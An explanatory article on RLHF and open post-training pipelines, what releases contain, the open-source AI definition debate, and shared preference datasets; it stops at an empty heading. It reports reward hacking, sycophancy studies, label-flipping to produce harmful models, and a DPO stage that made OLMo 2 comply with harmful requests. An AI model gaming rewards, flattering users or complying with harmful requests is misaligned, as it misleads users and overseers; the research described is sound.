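# Open release of RLHF training code and datasets, and how others retrain chatbots with them

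## How chatbots are trained, and how the training became public

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for turning a language model into a chatbot. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to write answers that the second model rates highly. The companies behind the best-known chatbots keep most of their RLHF code and data private, but since 2022 other companies, research institutes and volunteer groups have published theirs. A release that includes both the data and the code is an open pipeline. A third party with enough computing power, here called a retrainer, can download one, swap in other data and leave out the safety training if they choose, producing a chatbot for medicine, for a company's customer service or for a language that the large developers neglect.

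### From text predictor to chatbot

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first phase of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Much of the text comes from the web. About 60% of GPT-3's training data came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, according to *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026). A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

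Base models hold a great deal of information but are awkward to use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to their training goal, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. The paper introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. One of its sample prompts is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A base model may answer this, or it may just as well continue with more requests of the same kind, because on the web such a line could easily be part of a list of writing exercises. Post-training is everything the developer does after training the base model to make it useful and safe, and InstructGPT's had three stages.

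Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. A person writes a good answer to the career prompt, say five concrete suggestions in a friendly tone, and the developer trains the base model to reproduce it, along with answers to thousands of other prompts. OpenAI hired 40 contractors for the labelling, picked by a screening test, and the SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model responds like an assistant, but it has only been trained to imitate good answers and hasn't been shown bad ones.

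For the second stage, the SFT model writes several answers to the career prompt, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. One answer might be specific and useful, another might suggest a holiday five times, a third might stop at four ideas, and a fourth might scold the user. The contractor ranks these answers instead of writing one. A ranking of four answers gives six preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a label that marks the better one. OpenAI collected rankings on 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number that is higher the more the contractors would probably have liked the answer. The reward model can score millions of answers, far more than the tens of thousands that people can rank.

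The last stage, reinforcement learning, uses the SFT model, the reward model and a new set of prompts without human-written answers (OpenAI used 31,000). The SFT model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, answers to the career prompt that contain five distinct, usable ideas replace those that contain four. This produces the finished chatbot. OpenAI could then collect new rankings of the chatbot's answers and repeat the second and third stages.

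The reward model is the weak point, because it only approximates human judgement. If training runs long enough, the chatbot drifts towards answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this drift at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained chatbots against one reward model and used the other to check the scores. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, scores from the reward model used in training were higher than scores from the other, so part of the apparent improvement was not real.

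Used in moderation, the method worked well. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Outsiders had good reason to want the method. Hardly any of them could train a model of GPT-3's size, but a model a hundred times smaller was feasible, and post-training seemed to make up the difference.

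When other people use this method, it matters a good deal whose feedback they train on and whether they include safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The people who supply the comparisons decide what counts as a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted their model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly. Anthropic's team gathered separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that it was much easier to get harmful answers from models trained on the helpfulness data alone. The same code can therefore produce a chatbot that usually declines harmful requests or one that often complies with them, depending on the training data.

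A later extension does without the reward model for some prompts. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a short program can check the answer, and the chatbot earns a reward only when the program confirms that the answer is correct. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*. It needs no preference pairs, and the program is harder to exploit than a reward model. It does not work for the career prompt, which has no correct answer. For such prompts, developers still depend on human preferences or on another language model acting as judge.

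### The first public versions, 2022 to 2023

Researchers had applied RLHF to simulated robots and Atari games as early as 2017, and later to text summaries. OpenAI's March 2022 paper described the three stages clearly enough for others to copy, but the company did not release the full pipeline. Outsiders could send prompts to the models over the internet but could not retrain them.

A month later, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published their helpfulness comparisons as HH-RLHF and promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. They argued that finding the failures of advanced AI would take a community of experts able to test systems for themselves, and that this community could not form while each organisation kept its knowledge to itself. They also feared that companies would come to treat such data as a commercial advantage, which could make the whole field less safe. They accepted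 that language models could be misused to do harm, but wrote that "no such argument can be made for alignment data".

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's next page, which says that a developer who can optimise for harmlessness can "flip the sign" and get a harmful system. This had already happened by accident when researchers fine-tuning GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, made a sign error in their code and produced a model that wrote fluent text with the most negative sentiment possible. A preference pair has a better answer and a worse one, and swapping the labels takes a line of code. This refutes the argument that the data cannot be misused, but not the argument from scientific openness. Whether a person with bad intentions would need the data is a separate question.

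Data was of limited use without software to train models on it. In October 2022 CarperAI, a new lab within the research collective EleutherAI, released trlX, which it described as the first public implementation of RLHF for models with billions of parameters. It also announced a coalition with data-labelling and hosting companies, including Scale AI and Hugging Face, to train and release an instruction-following model. CarperAI's first motive was to widen access to models like InstructGPT, which were either unreleased or reachable only through their owners' interfaces, and so less valuable to academics, hobbyists and smaller companies. It wanted to do for these models what Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable model, had done for image generation.

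CarperAI's second motive was safety. It wrote that language models can spread misinformation and reinforce social biases, and that training with RLHF "dramatically reduces these risks" while making the models more useful. OpenAI's results, the best evidence available at the time, support a weaker claim. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a standard test. It produced about 25% less toxic text when prompted to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. Anthropic's researchers likewise found that the gender biases of their RLHF models closely followed those of the base models. "Dramatically" might fit the truthfulness result, but it is too strong for the others. These results also come from models whose developers set out to make them safer, whereas anyone using the published tools could train for something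 else.

Meanwhile, LAION, a non-profit known for its large image dataset, was planning an assistant that anyone could extend and that would be small enough to run on consumer hardware. Open Source For You's *Open Source Versions Of The ChatGPT Training Algorithm Goes Live* described three projects as of January 2023: trlX, the beginning of LAION's OpenAssistant, and a version by Phil Wang, an independent engineer. None of them came with a trained model, and Wang estimated that producing one could cost "millions of dollars in compute + data".

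In March 2023, the makers of Colossal-AI, a package for training large models, released ColossalChat. The announcement, Synced's *ColossalChat*, called it the first complete open RLHF pipeline. Stanford's Alpaca and similar projects had stopped after supervised fine-tuning, while ColossalChat included code for all three stages, built on Meta's LLaMA base model. It also came with about 100,000 questions and answers in English and Chinese, which had cost roughly $900 to annotate. Its makers promised businesses lower costs and a way to keep company secrets from leaking through other firms' chatbots. But businesses could not use ColossalChat commercially, because LLaMA's licence allowed only non-commercial use and some of the training data came from OpenAI's models, whose terms forbade building competitors with it. The announcement also claimed that ColossalChat's quality matched ChatGPT's, based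 on a few sample answers.

In April 2023, OpenAssistant released a large body of human feedback that anyone could use, which the other projects had lacked. More than 13,500 volunteers had written and rated conversations in 35 languages, and the project released the data and code under a permissive licence, along with trained models. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) gave the "monopolization of access to quality data" by a few laboratories as their reason. They considered alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, one of the most crucial research areas of the time, and objected that only insiders could take part. Their argument is close to Anthropic's case for sharing, though they made it from outside those laboratories.

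In Microsoft's *DeepSpeed-Chat*, Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) wrote that existing software often used less than 5% of what the hardware could do, and they offered a faster alternative, a single script that ran all three InstructGPT stages. On one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, it turned a base model with 13 billion parameters into a chatbot in 13.6 hours. A model a tenth of that size took 2.2 hours on a single GPU. The work no longer required the millions Wang had cited, partly because the engineering was better and partly because the script started from a free base model and made one pass over a modest amount of existing data. Yao and colleagues called this "democratizing", a word OpenAssistant had used in its title and CarperAI in its announcement.

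### Longer recipes, and who can still afford them

The releases of 2023 copied a method from 2022, and the leading laboratories had moved on. The later public pipelines tried to catch up:

- In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and recipe of Tülu 3, at a time when, as Lambert and colleagues noted, no model in the top 50 of the public ranking Chatbot Arena had published its post-training data.
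- A year later the same institute went further with Olmo 3, for which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage from the pretraining text onward, so that others could intervene at any point and trace a model's reasoning back to its training data.
- In September 2026, the month in which the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanied another release of data and code for every stage, Amazon researchers documented an eight-stage recipe built entirely on public data and open-source components (Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*).
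- In October 2026 the open-development project Marin released its Snowball model, which Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, placed nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, meaning models whose weights anyone can download.

In a lecture at Cornell University on 20 November 2026, Nathan Lambert, who led the Tülu 3 work and now runs the non-profit Trillium Labs, described how the recipes had changed (Lambert 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*). Through 2023, he said, the standard was InstructGPT's three stages. In 2024 developers added further stages and RLVR. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and large-scale reinforcement learning became central. By 2026 developers were training several specialist models from a common starting point, one for each field,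 and then training a single final model to match all of them. That last step is a form of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Lambert judged that recipes had changed more in the past year than in the three years before it.

Rufus-Air follows the older plan of training one model through many stages. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on 9 million examples, compared with about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and following instructions comes next, followed by three stages of practice at using tools, writing software and searching the web. RLHF, once a third of the method, is now the last of eight stages. Chang and colleagues chose the order largely by how easily a model can cheat each reward. Programs that check a solution are the hardest to fool, so the stages that use them come early. A judge of open-ended quality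 is the easiest to fool, so RLHF, which covers requests like the career prompt, comes last, when the model has the least time to exploit the judge. RLHF still adds something the other stages do not, raising the model's score on a creative writing comparison from 38.6 to 53.0, though the official chatbot built by the base model's developer scores 60.3.

The work is messier than a list of eight stages suggests. Marin's researchers trained more than 100 variants of Snowball. They built the released version from 14 of them using four techniques, one of which is merging the weights of several models. Most of the intermediate versions got worse on at least some tests.

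All this costs money, and Lambert opened the lecture with a warning: "Frontier, complete post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible". He compared the situation to pretraining at the beginning of 2023, and said it could be solved with a lot of funding and commitment. One estimate Lambert showed, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts post-training at 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 and 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The figures for the later quarters are projections. The growth comes fairly clearly from reinforcement learning, where the model has to finish an attempt before anything can score it, and the attempts have grown long. Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat figures from 2023 were calculated for answers of 256 tokens. In a recent production run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt took two minutes for an instruction-following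 task, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for a software engineering task.

Outsiders with enough money can buy computing power, but they also lack tasks for post-training. Pretraining could draw on Wikipedia, public code and the rest of the web, which people had built for other reasons. Hall points out that no comparable public stock of tasks exists. Feuer reports that other new laboratories get around the shortage by buying closed datasets from brokers and building private software.

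The Amazon team is more optimistic and says its recipe needs little enough computing for teams outside the frontier laboratories to use. But the supervised fine-tuning alone ran on 512 Nvidia H200 GPUs, which a well-funded institute might rent but the hobbyists in CarperAI's announcement could not. Lambert's warning is about complete post-training at the frontier, which most retrainers do not want to do. A hospital or a publisher in a small language can start from a finished public model and change one part of it. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, himself describes efficient models for specialised fields as a core product of the open-model economy.

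Open pipelines also remain rare among models labeled "open". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Most provided downloadable weights and little else.

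## What a release contains and what outsiders can do with it

A chatbot's weights are enough to run it and to train it further. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights alone which training examples produced a particular habit, and they cannot return to an earlier stage and train the chatbot differently. They need the other parts of a release to do those things, and the developer can publish or withhold each part separately.

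### The parts, one by one

With the final weights, an outsider can run the chatbot on their own hardware, test it without asking the developer and continue its training on new examples. If the developer also publishes the base model, an outsider can replace all of the post-training instead of adding to it. Alibaba has not published the base model of Qwen 3 32B, as Ettinger and colleagues note, so anyone who retrains Qwen 3 32B starts with whatever habits Alibaba trained into it.

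Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Tülu 3 has one from after SFT, one from after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and one from after RLVR. A retrainer can start from any of them. A researcher can put the same question to two neighbouring checkpoints to see what the stage between them changed, which is impossible with the final weights alone. Outsiders with enough hardware can also continue a run from where it stopped. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did this itself after releasing Olmo 3, continuing the model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. In a blog post, *Olmo 3: Charting a path through the model flow* (2025), the institute reported a gain of more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions.

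The training data consists of prompts, SFT answers and preference pairs. Prompts are useful even without answers, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. For the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air, Amazon's team took 75,815 prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, ignored the dataset's answers and labels, and used a public reward model, Skywork, for all scoring. A retrainer who has the SFT answers can translate them, rewrite them in a house style or replace them with medical ones, while a team without them has to write or generate its own. Preference pairs record which answers the developer favoured, and without them outsiders can't check whether a chatbot habit such as flattery began there. Outsiders also need the training data to check whether test questions leaked into it.

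Reinforcement learning needs something to score the answers. A public reward model lets retrainers score new answers immediately and lets critics test which answers it scores highly. If the developer withholds it, a team can train a substitute from the preference pairs. If those are missing too, the team has to guess at the developer's standards. For mathematics, the scorer is a short program. For software engineering, it is a task environment containing the faulty code, tools for working on it and tests that check whether the repair worked. A prompt that says "fix this bug" is useless without that environment. Retrainers also need somewhere to run these environments. Amazon's service can hold about ten thousand of them at once, and Chang and colleagues put its upkeep at roughly $10,000 a month.

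Training code saves a retrainer months of engineering, but it is of little use without the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. For Olmo 3's SFT, Ai2 tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, that search cost about $74,000, and anyone who starts from the same base model and data can use the resulting rate instead of repeating the search. Settings can also change during a run. In Rufus-Air's coding stage, between 11% and 28% of the answers were hitting a limit of 64,000 tokens and therefore taught the model nothing. The team doubled the limit after 23 rounds, and a retrainer who kept one limit throughout would get a different model.

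Training logs record such changes, along with the model's progress at each step, so a retrainer can notice early that a run is going wrong. Evaluation code lets outsiders check the developer's scores and measure their own versions the same way. Scores are noisy. When Amazon's team reran the same 30 competition problems on the same checkpoint, the result moved by 4.6 points. Without the evaluation code, an outsider whose copy scores three points lower cannot easily tell whether the training or the testing was different.

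### Four releases compared

| | Weights only (such as Qwen 3 32B) | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 | Marin Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Not public for Qwen 3 32B | Meta's Llama 3.1: weights public, training text private | Ai2's own: weights and training text public | Marin's own, developed in public |
| Post-training checkpoints | Final only | After SFT, DPO and RLVR, at three sizes | After each stage, for several variants | Final model, plus a public map of over 100 variants |
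| SFT data and preference data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model | No | One, shared by all three sizes | None listed | None listed |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | No | Mathematics and instruction following | Mathematics, code, instruction following and chat | Yes |
| Training code and settings | No | Yes | Yes, with data-processing code | Yes, in one public repository |
| Evaluation code | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a written evaluation policy |
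| Training logs | No | None listed | Yes | Experiments and design decisions for each variant |
| Can outsiders repeat the post-training? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can outsiders repeat the pretraining? | No | No | Yes, with enough money | Yes, with enough money |

The Olmo 3 release has no reward model, but outsiders can still repeat its preference training because DPO does not need one. Tülu 3 has a bigger gap because the text used to train its base model, Meta's Llama 3.1, is private. Lambert and colleagues published everything they added, but outsiders cannot trace a habit that was already in the base model back to its source. Ai2 closed this gap with Olmo 3 by releasing 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text, the selection it trained on, and a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less computing power.

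Marin's release is the least tidy of the three open ones but in some ways the most informative. According to Feuer, all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is public on GitHub and the chat service Discord, and he promised a full technical report for November 2026. The map gives the data, code and reasoning behind each variant, including the dead ends that a finished report would normally leave out. Before the release, outside researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre built their own versions, one better at working in a computer terminal and another better at correcting its own mistakes.

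### Repeating a run or adapting it

"Reproducible" can mean that outsiders can repeat a run with the same data, code and settings and get nearly the same model, or that they can reach a similar result using their own substitutes for whatever is missing. An auditor checking a developer's claims needs the first kind of reproducibility, while a competitor may be satisfied with the second. Most retrainers want to adapt the recipe instead. A hospital, for example, might replace the general answers with medical ones and leave the rest alone, which requires working code and sensible settings more than an exact record of the original run.

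Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Snowball allow outsiders to do all of this for post-training. If a release contains only weights, outsiders can adapt the chatbot only in a narrow way, by training the finished model further. They might match its scores using other data, but they could not tell how close their method was to the original.

Rufus-Air is harder to classify as open or closed. Chang and colleagues call it "open and reproducible" and describe its stages, rewards and filters in unusual detail. All SFT examples come from 17 public datasets, which the report names. But Amazon trained the model with Rufus-Slime and Rufus-Gym, its own software built on open tools, ran many of the tests through an internal evaluation layer, and used an internal search service for the search stage. Amazon also generated about 27,000 of its own instruction-following prompts and conversations. The report's abstract, introduction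 and conclusion offer no download of the weights, the filtered data or Amazon's software, though Amazon may have put some of these online separately.

The filters also make the run harder to repeat. In several stages the team dropped prompts that its model already solved more than 80% of the time, so another team with a slightly different model would keep different prompts. Working from the report alone, a team with tens of GPU servers could not repeat the run, but it could probably reach a similar result or borrow a single stage, which is the use Chang and colleagues have in mind.

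### How much data "open source" requires

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, chose which of these standards to apply to AI when it published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that the definition requires the weights and the complete code for training and running the system, but not the training data. According to BigDATAwire (2024), the code has to include the settings and the programs that filtered the data. For the data itself, the developer only has to give enough information "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", not enough to repeat the original training run. According to JD Supra's *Opening up about AI*, this involves a complete description of all the data and lists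 of what is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, with directions for getting it.

Critics objected within days. Kühn (2024), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, complained that the definition "fails to require reproducibility by the public" of the scientific process behind these systems. A year later, FOSS Force (2025) reported that two prominent critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, were still unconvinced. The OSI has since summarized the definition in stricter terms than the 2024 wording. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* lists the complete training data as a requirement and accepts detailed information instead only where the developer cannot distribute the data.

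An article at All Things Open defends the compromise on legal grounds. European copyright law lets developers train on protected text in some circumstances but does not let them redistribute it, so a duty to publish training data would push open-source developers towards smaller datasets. It would also rule out any open-source model built on private data, such as medical records. This is a good reason not to force a hospital to publish its patients' conversations, but a weaker reason to call its model open source, since the hospital could release the weights and code under another name. A description of the data is a poor substitute for the data in research into a model's behaviour, because researchers need to search the data, score it and train on altered versions of it.

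### Tracing a chatbot's words

OlmoTrace, a tool from Ai2, takes an answer from one of the institute's chatbots and finds passages that appear word for word in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool searches all the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the predecessor of Olmo 3. That data contains 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, 1.6 billion of them from post-training. To make the search fast, the team sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. For each position in the answer, a single lookup finds the longest passage that also occurs in the data. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance. The process takes four and a half seconds for an average answer of about 450 tokens.

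In one example, the chatbot solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and OlmoTrace found a step of its calculation, the number of ways to choose four things from ten, in the post-training data. The step is standard arithmetic, so the model may not have copied it, and Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that a document caused the output. The tool can also miss a real source because it finds only exact matches. In preliminary tests on code with renamed variables, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OlmoTrace trailed a rival method by 30 to 45 percentage points at ranking the true source of passages longer than 15 tokens.

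### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared even if no single document explains it. Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them, because people who compare answers tend to like being agreed with. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face. They ran three sycophancy tests on the checkpoints from each stage, which gave nine comparisons. In all nine, the score after SFT was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On one test, which measures whether a model protects the user's self-image, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% as a base model, 74.5% after SFT and 73.7% after DPO.

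To look for the source in the training data, they then measured how each model's internal activity differed between answers that agree with the user and answers that do not. They scored samples of the data by how strongly each sample produced the "agreeing" pattern. SFT examples scored about as high as preference examples on average, but the models' training included 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

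This is good evidence against preference training as the main cause in these three models, but it does not establish that SFT is the cause. The 92% figure includes any sycophancy the base model already had. All three base models did worse than their SFT versions on a test of whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. Olmo 3's largest increase in agreeing with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from RLVR, which involves no human preferences. Human preferences may also have influenced SFT indirectly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because larger chatbots that had been through preference training wrote many of the SFT answers.

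In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that the safety-related values of Olmo 3 7B followed a different pattern, growing stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO.

### Finding the examples behind a behaviour

Something similar happened to OLMo 2 7B. After SFT the model refused certain harmful requests, but after DPO it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Nobody had planted this behaviour. Two outsiders, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, used the public data to trace its source. They describe the work in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

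They began with 150 requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO checkpoint answered. For each request, they ran both responses through the SFT model, recorded its internal activity and subtracted one record from the other. They averaged these differences to get a numerical pattern that represented complying instead of refusing. They then calculated the same kind of difference for the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs used for DPO, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched the pattern.

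To check that the top-ranked pairs really were responsible, they changed the data and repeated the DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint:

- Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses to 120 test prompts by 63%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, instruction following or excessive refusal.
- Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut them by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics.
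- Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing the output of the four worst cut harmful responses by 84%.

Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 once the pattern was ready. Having a language model judge every pair cost $500 and worked less well, except when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri suggest that many of the top pairs have the wrong label. Whether a label is wrong depends partly on what the developer wants. In one pair, the preferred answer is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected answer declines to write it, and some developers would choose the poem. Either way, the retraining shows that changing these pairs changes the behaviour. It required the SFT checkpoint, the individual pairs and the DPO recipe, so the final weights alone would not have been enough.

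Researchers have since tried to predict such effects before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, break a model's internal activity down into features that roughly correspond to concepts, then test which features are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They applied this to Dolci, the preference data for Olmo 3, which contains about 260,000 pairs according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*. The method identified a loss of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also identified changes nobody would have thought to test for, such as Olmo's greater willingness to fulfill a cluster of requests for fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish (Ai2, 2026). Sun and colleagues likewise used the data alone to predict changes in the model's values. Their predicted ranking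 correlated with the actual one at 0.741, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Filtering can help with SFT data as well. *Concept Influence* reports that a model trained on the "safest" 5% of the OpenAssistant conversations was as capable as one trained on all of them and behaved less harmfully. But *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports tests of many standard methods for finding the examples responsible for a behaviour, including several like Goodfire's, and none beat random selection for most behaviours. For example, removing the 10% of documents that the methods picked out did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

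The two sets of results are compatible if the behaviours are of different kinds. Goodfire's researchers studied a narrow behaviour that thousands of preference pairs taught directly, each contrasting a compliant answer with a refusal. A reassuring tone is part of a general assistant manner, and the filtering study found that a model can learn most of that manner from a narrow part of the SFT data, such as coding problems alone. If almost any part of the data can teach the tone, a model will still learn it after a tenth of the data is removed.

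## The shared datasets and what can be wrong with them

Public post-training data comes as long lists of records, nearly all of which take one of three forms. The examples here are invented.

| Kind of record | Prompt | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, for SFT | "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" | One answer to imitate: "Blot it with a dry cloth, without rubbing. Then dab on cold water and blot again until the cloth comes away clean." |
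| Preference pair, for a reward model or DPO | The same question | Two answers and a label. Answer A is the one above. Answer B is "Pour bleach on the stain and scrub hard." The label marks A as better. |
| Task with a checker, for RLVR | "A carpet measures 3.5 m by 4.2 m and costs €38 per square metre. What is the total price?" | No answer to imitate, only a short program that reads the last number in the reply and returns 1 for 558.60 and 0 for anything else. |

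A mistake has a different effect in each. If the demonstration recommends bleach, the chatbot learns to recommend bleach. The preference pair contains a good answer and a bad one, and the label determines which the chatbot learns to prefer. An annotator who doesn't know that bleach ruins wool may well pick B. In the task, the mistake is most likely to be in the program that checks the answer. If it compares text instead of numbers, a chatbot that answers "558.6" gets no reward even though it has solved the problem.

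### Who writes the records

OpenAssistant relied on volunteers, who wrote one message at a time instead of whole conversations. The project arranged the messages in trees. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, several others wrote competing replies, further volunteers wrote follow-up questions to those replies, and so on. Every path from the opening prompt to a reply is a conversation that can serve as a demonstration. Volunteers also ranked the competing replies, which gives preference pairs. Where their rankings conflicted, the project merged them with a method from voting theory.

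Kilcher and colleagues counted 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings in 66,497 conversation trees, but only 10,968 of the trees were complete. Another 52,159 contained only an opening prompt. Contributors wrote so many prompts that the project used a lottery to choose which ones to continue. A good reply could take research, so the project rewarded it with more points on a public leaderboard. A separate "Trollboard" ranked the users who attracted the most complaints, so that moderators knew whom to check. The dataset covers many languages, but English and Spanish dominate, Spanish because prominent figures in Spain's machine learning community had publicised the project. A small number of enthusiasts wrote a large part of the data.

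To build HH-RLHF, Anthropic hired crowdworkers through the online piecework marketplaces Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and had them chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. For the helpfulness data, workers picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The dataset has about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, and chose which workers to keep by reading samples of their writing, without checking their labels. At one point, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data.

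When Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two agreed only about 63% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. The workers did little fact-checking and often preferred answers with broken web links, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful.

Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference (HelpSteer3) came three years later and involved far more checking. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe 40,476 preference pairs labelled by more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming questions and fluency for tasks in the 13 languages other than English. Three to five people independently rated how much better one response was than the other, from "slightly better" to "much better", and wrote a sentence or two of justification.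 They could search the web but not consult a chatbot. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if those were more than two points apart.

The reported agreement is very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it covers only the judgements that survived the filter, so a retrainer can't tell from it how often qualified people agreed before filtering. The filter also removes questions on which informed people differ, leaving fairly uncontroversial preferences. Annotators from Scale AI, who handled the general, science and programming questions, mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from Translated, who handled the other languages, leaned towards "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to be decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. They also filtered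 out unsafe prompts and answers, so a retrainer who wants to teach refusals needs another dataset.

Language models can replace most of this labour. For Tülu 3, the developers collected prompts, had four models answer each one, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one. The final collection contains 354,192 pairs, nearly nine times as many as HelpSteer3. The number of pairs can make a dataset look better than it is, because one set of answers can form many pairs. When the Tülu 3 team recombined the answers in an older dataset, UltraFeedback, the number of pairs rose from 64,000 to 383,000 without any new prompts, and the chatbot trained on them was on average no better.

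Wang and colleagues have two objections to using GPT-4 as the judge, besides the limits that OpenAI's terms place on such data. GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. It also scored only 86% on RewardBench, a test of how well a judge picks the better answer, which limits the quality of its labels. The second objection is weaker, because later in the same paper they reject RewardBench as out of date and biased, partly since GPT-4 itself decided some of the "correct" answers.

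Most demonstrations now come from models as well. Amazon used no teacher model of its own for Rufus-Air and paid for no new human annotation. Its SFT stage used 17 public datasets, and Chang and colleagues list who or what wrote them. At least 12 contain text by named models. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B each contributed to four, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS to three. The nine million examples therefore draw on about a dozen models, and a habit of DeepSeek-R1 could reach Rufus-Air through four different datasets.

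Datasets that draw on the same public sources as the tests can also contain the test questions. Amazon's team searched the SFT data for eight-word phrases that also appeared in the tests it planned to use, and removed 4,187 examples. Of these, 3,321 overlapped with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and all came from one synthetic dataset. The overlap hardly matters in a mix of nine million examples, but anyone who retrained a chatbot on that dataset alone and reported a Terminal-Bench score would have unknowingly misled readers.

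### Three preference datasets compared

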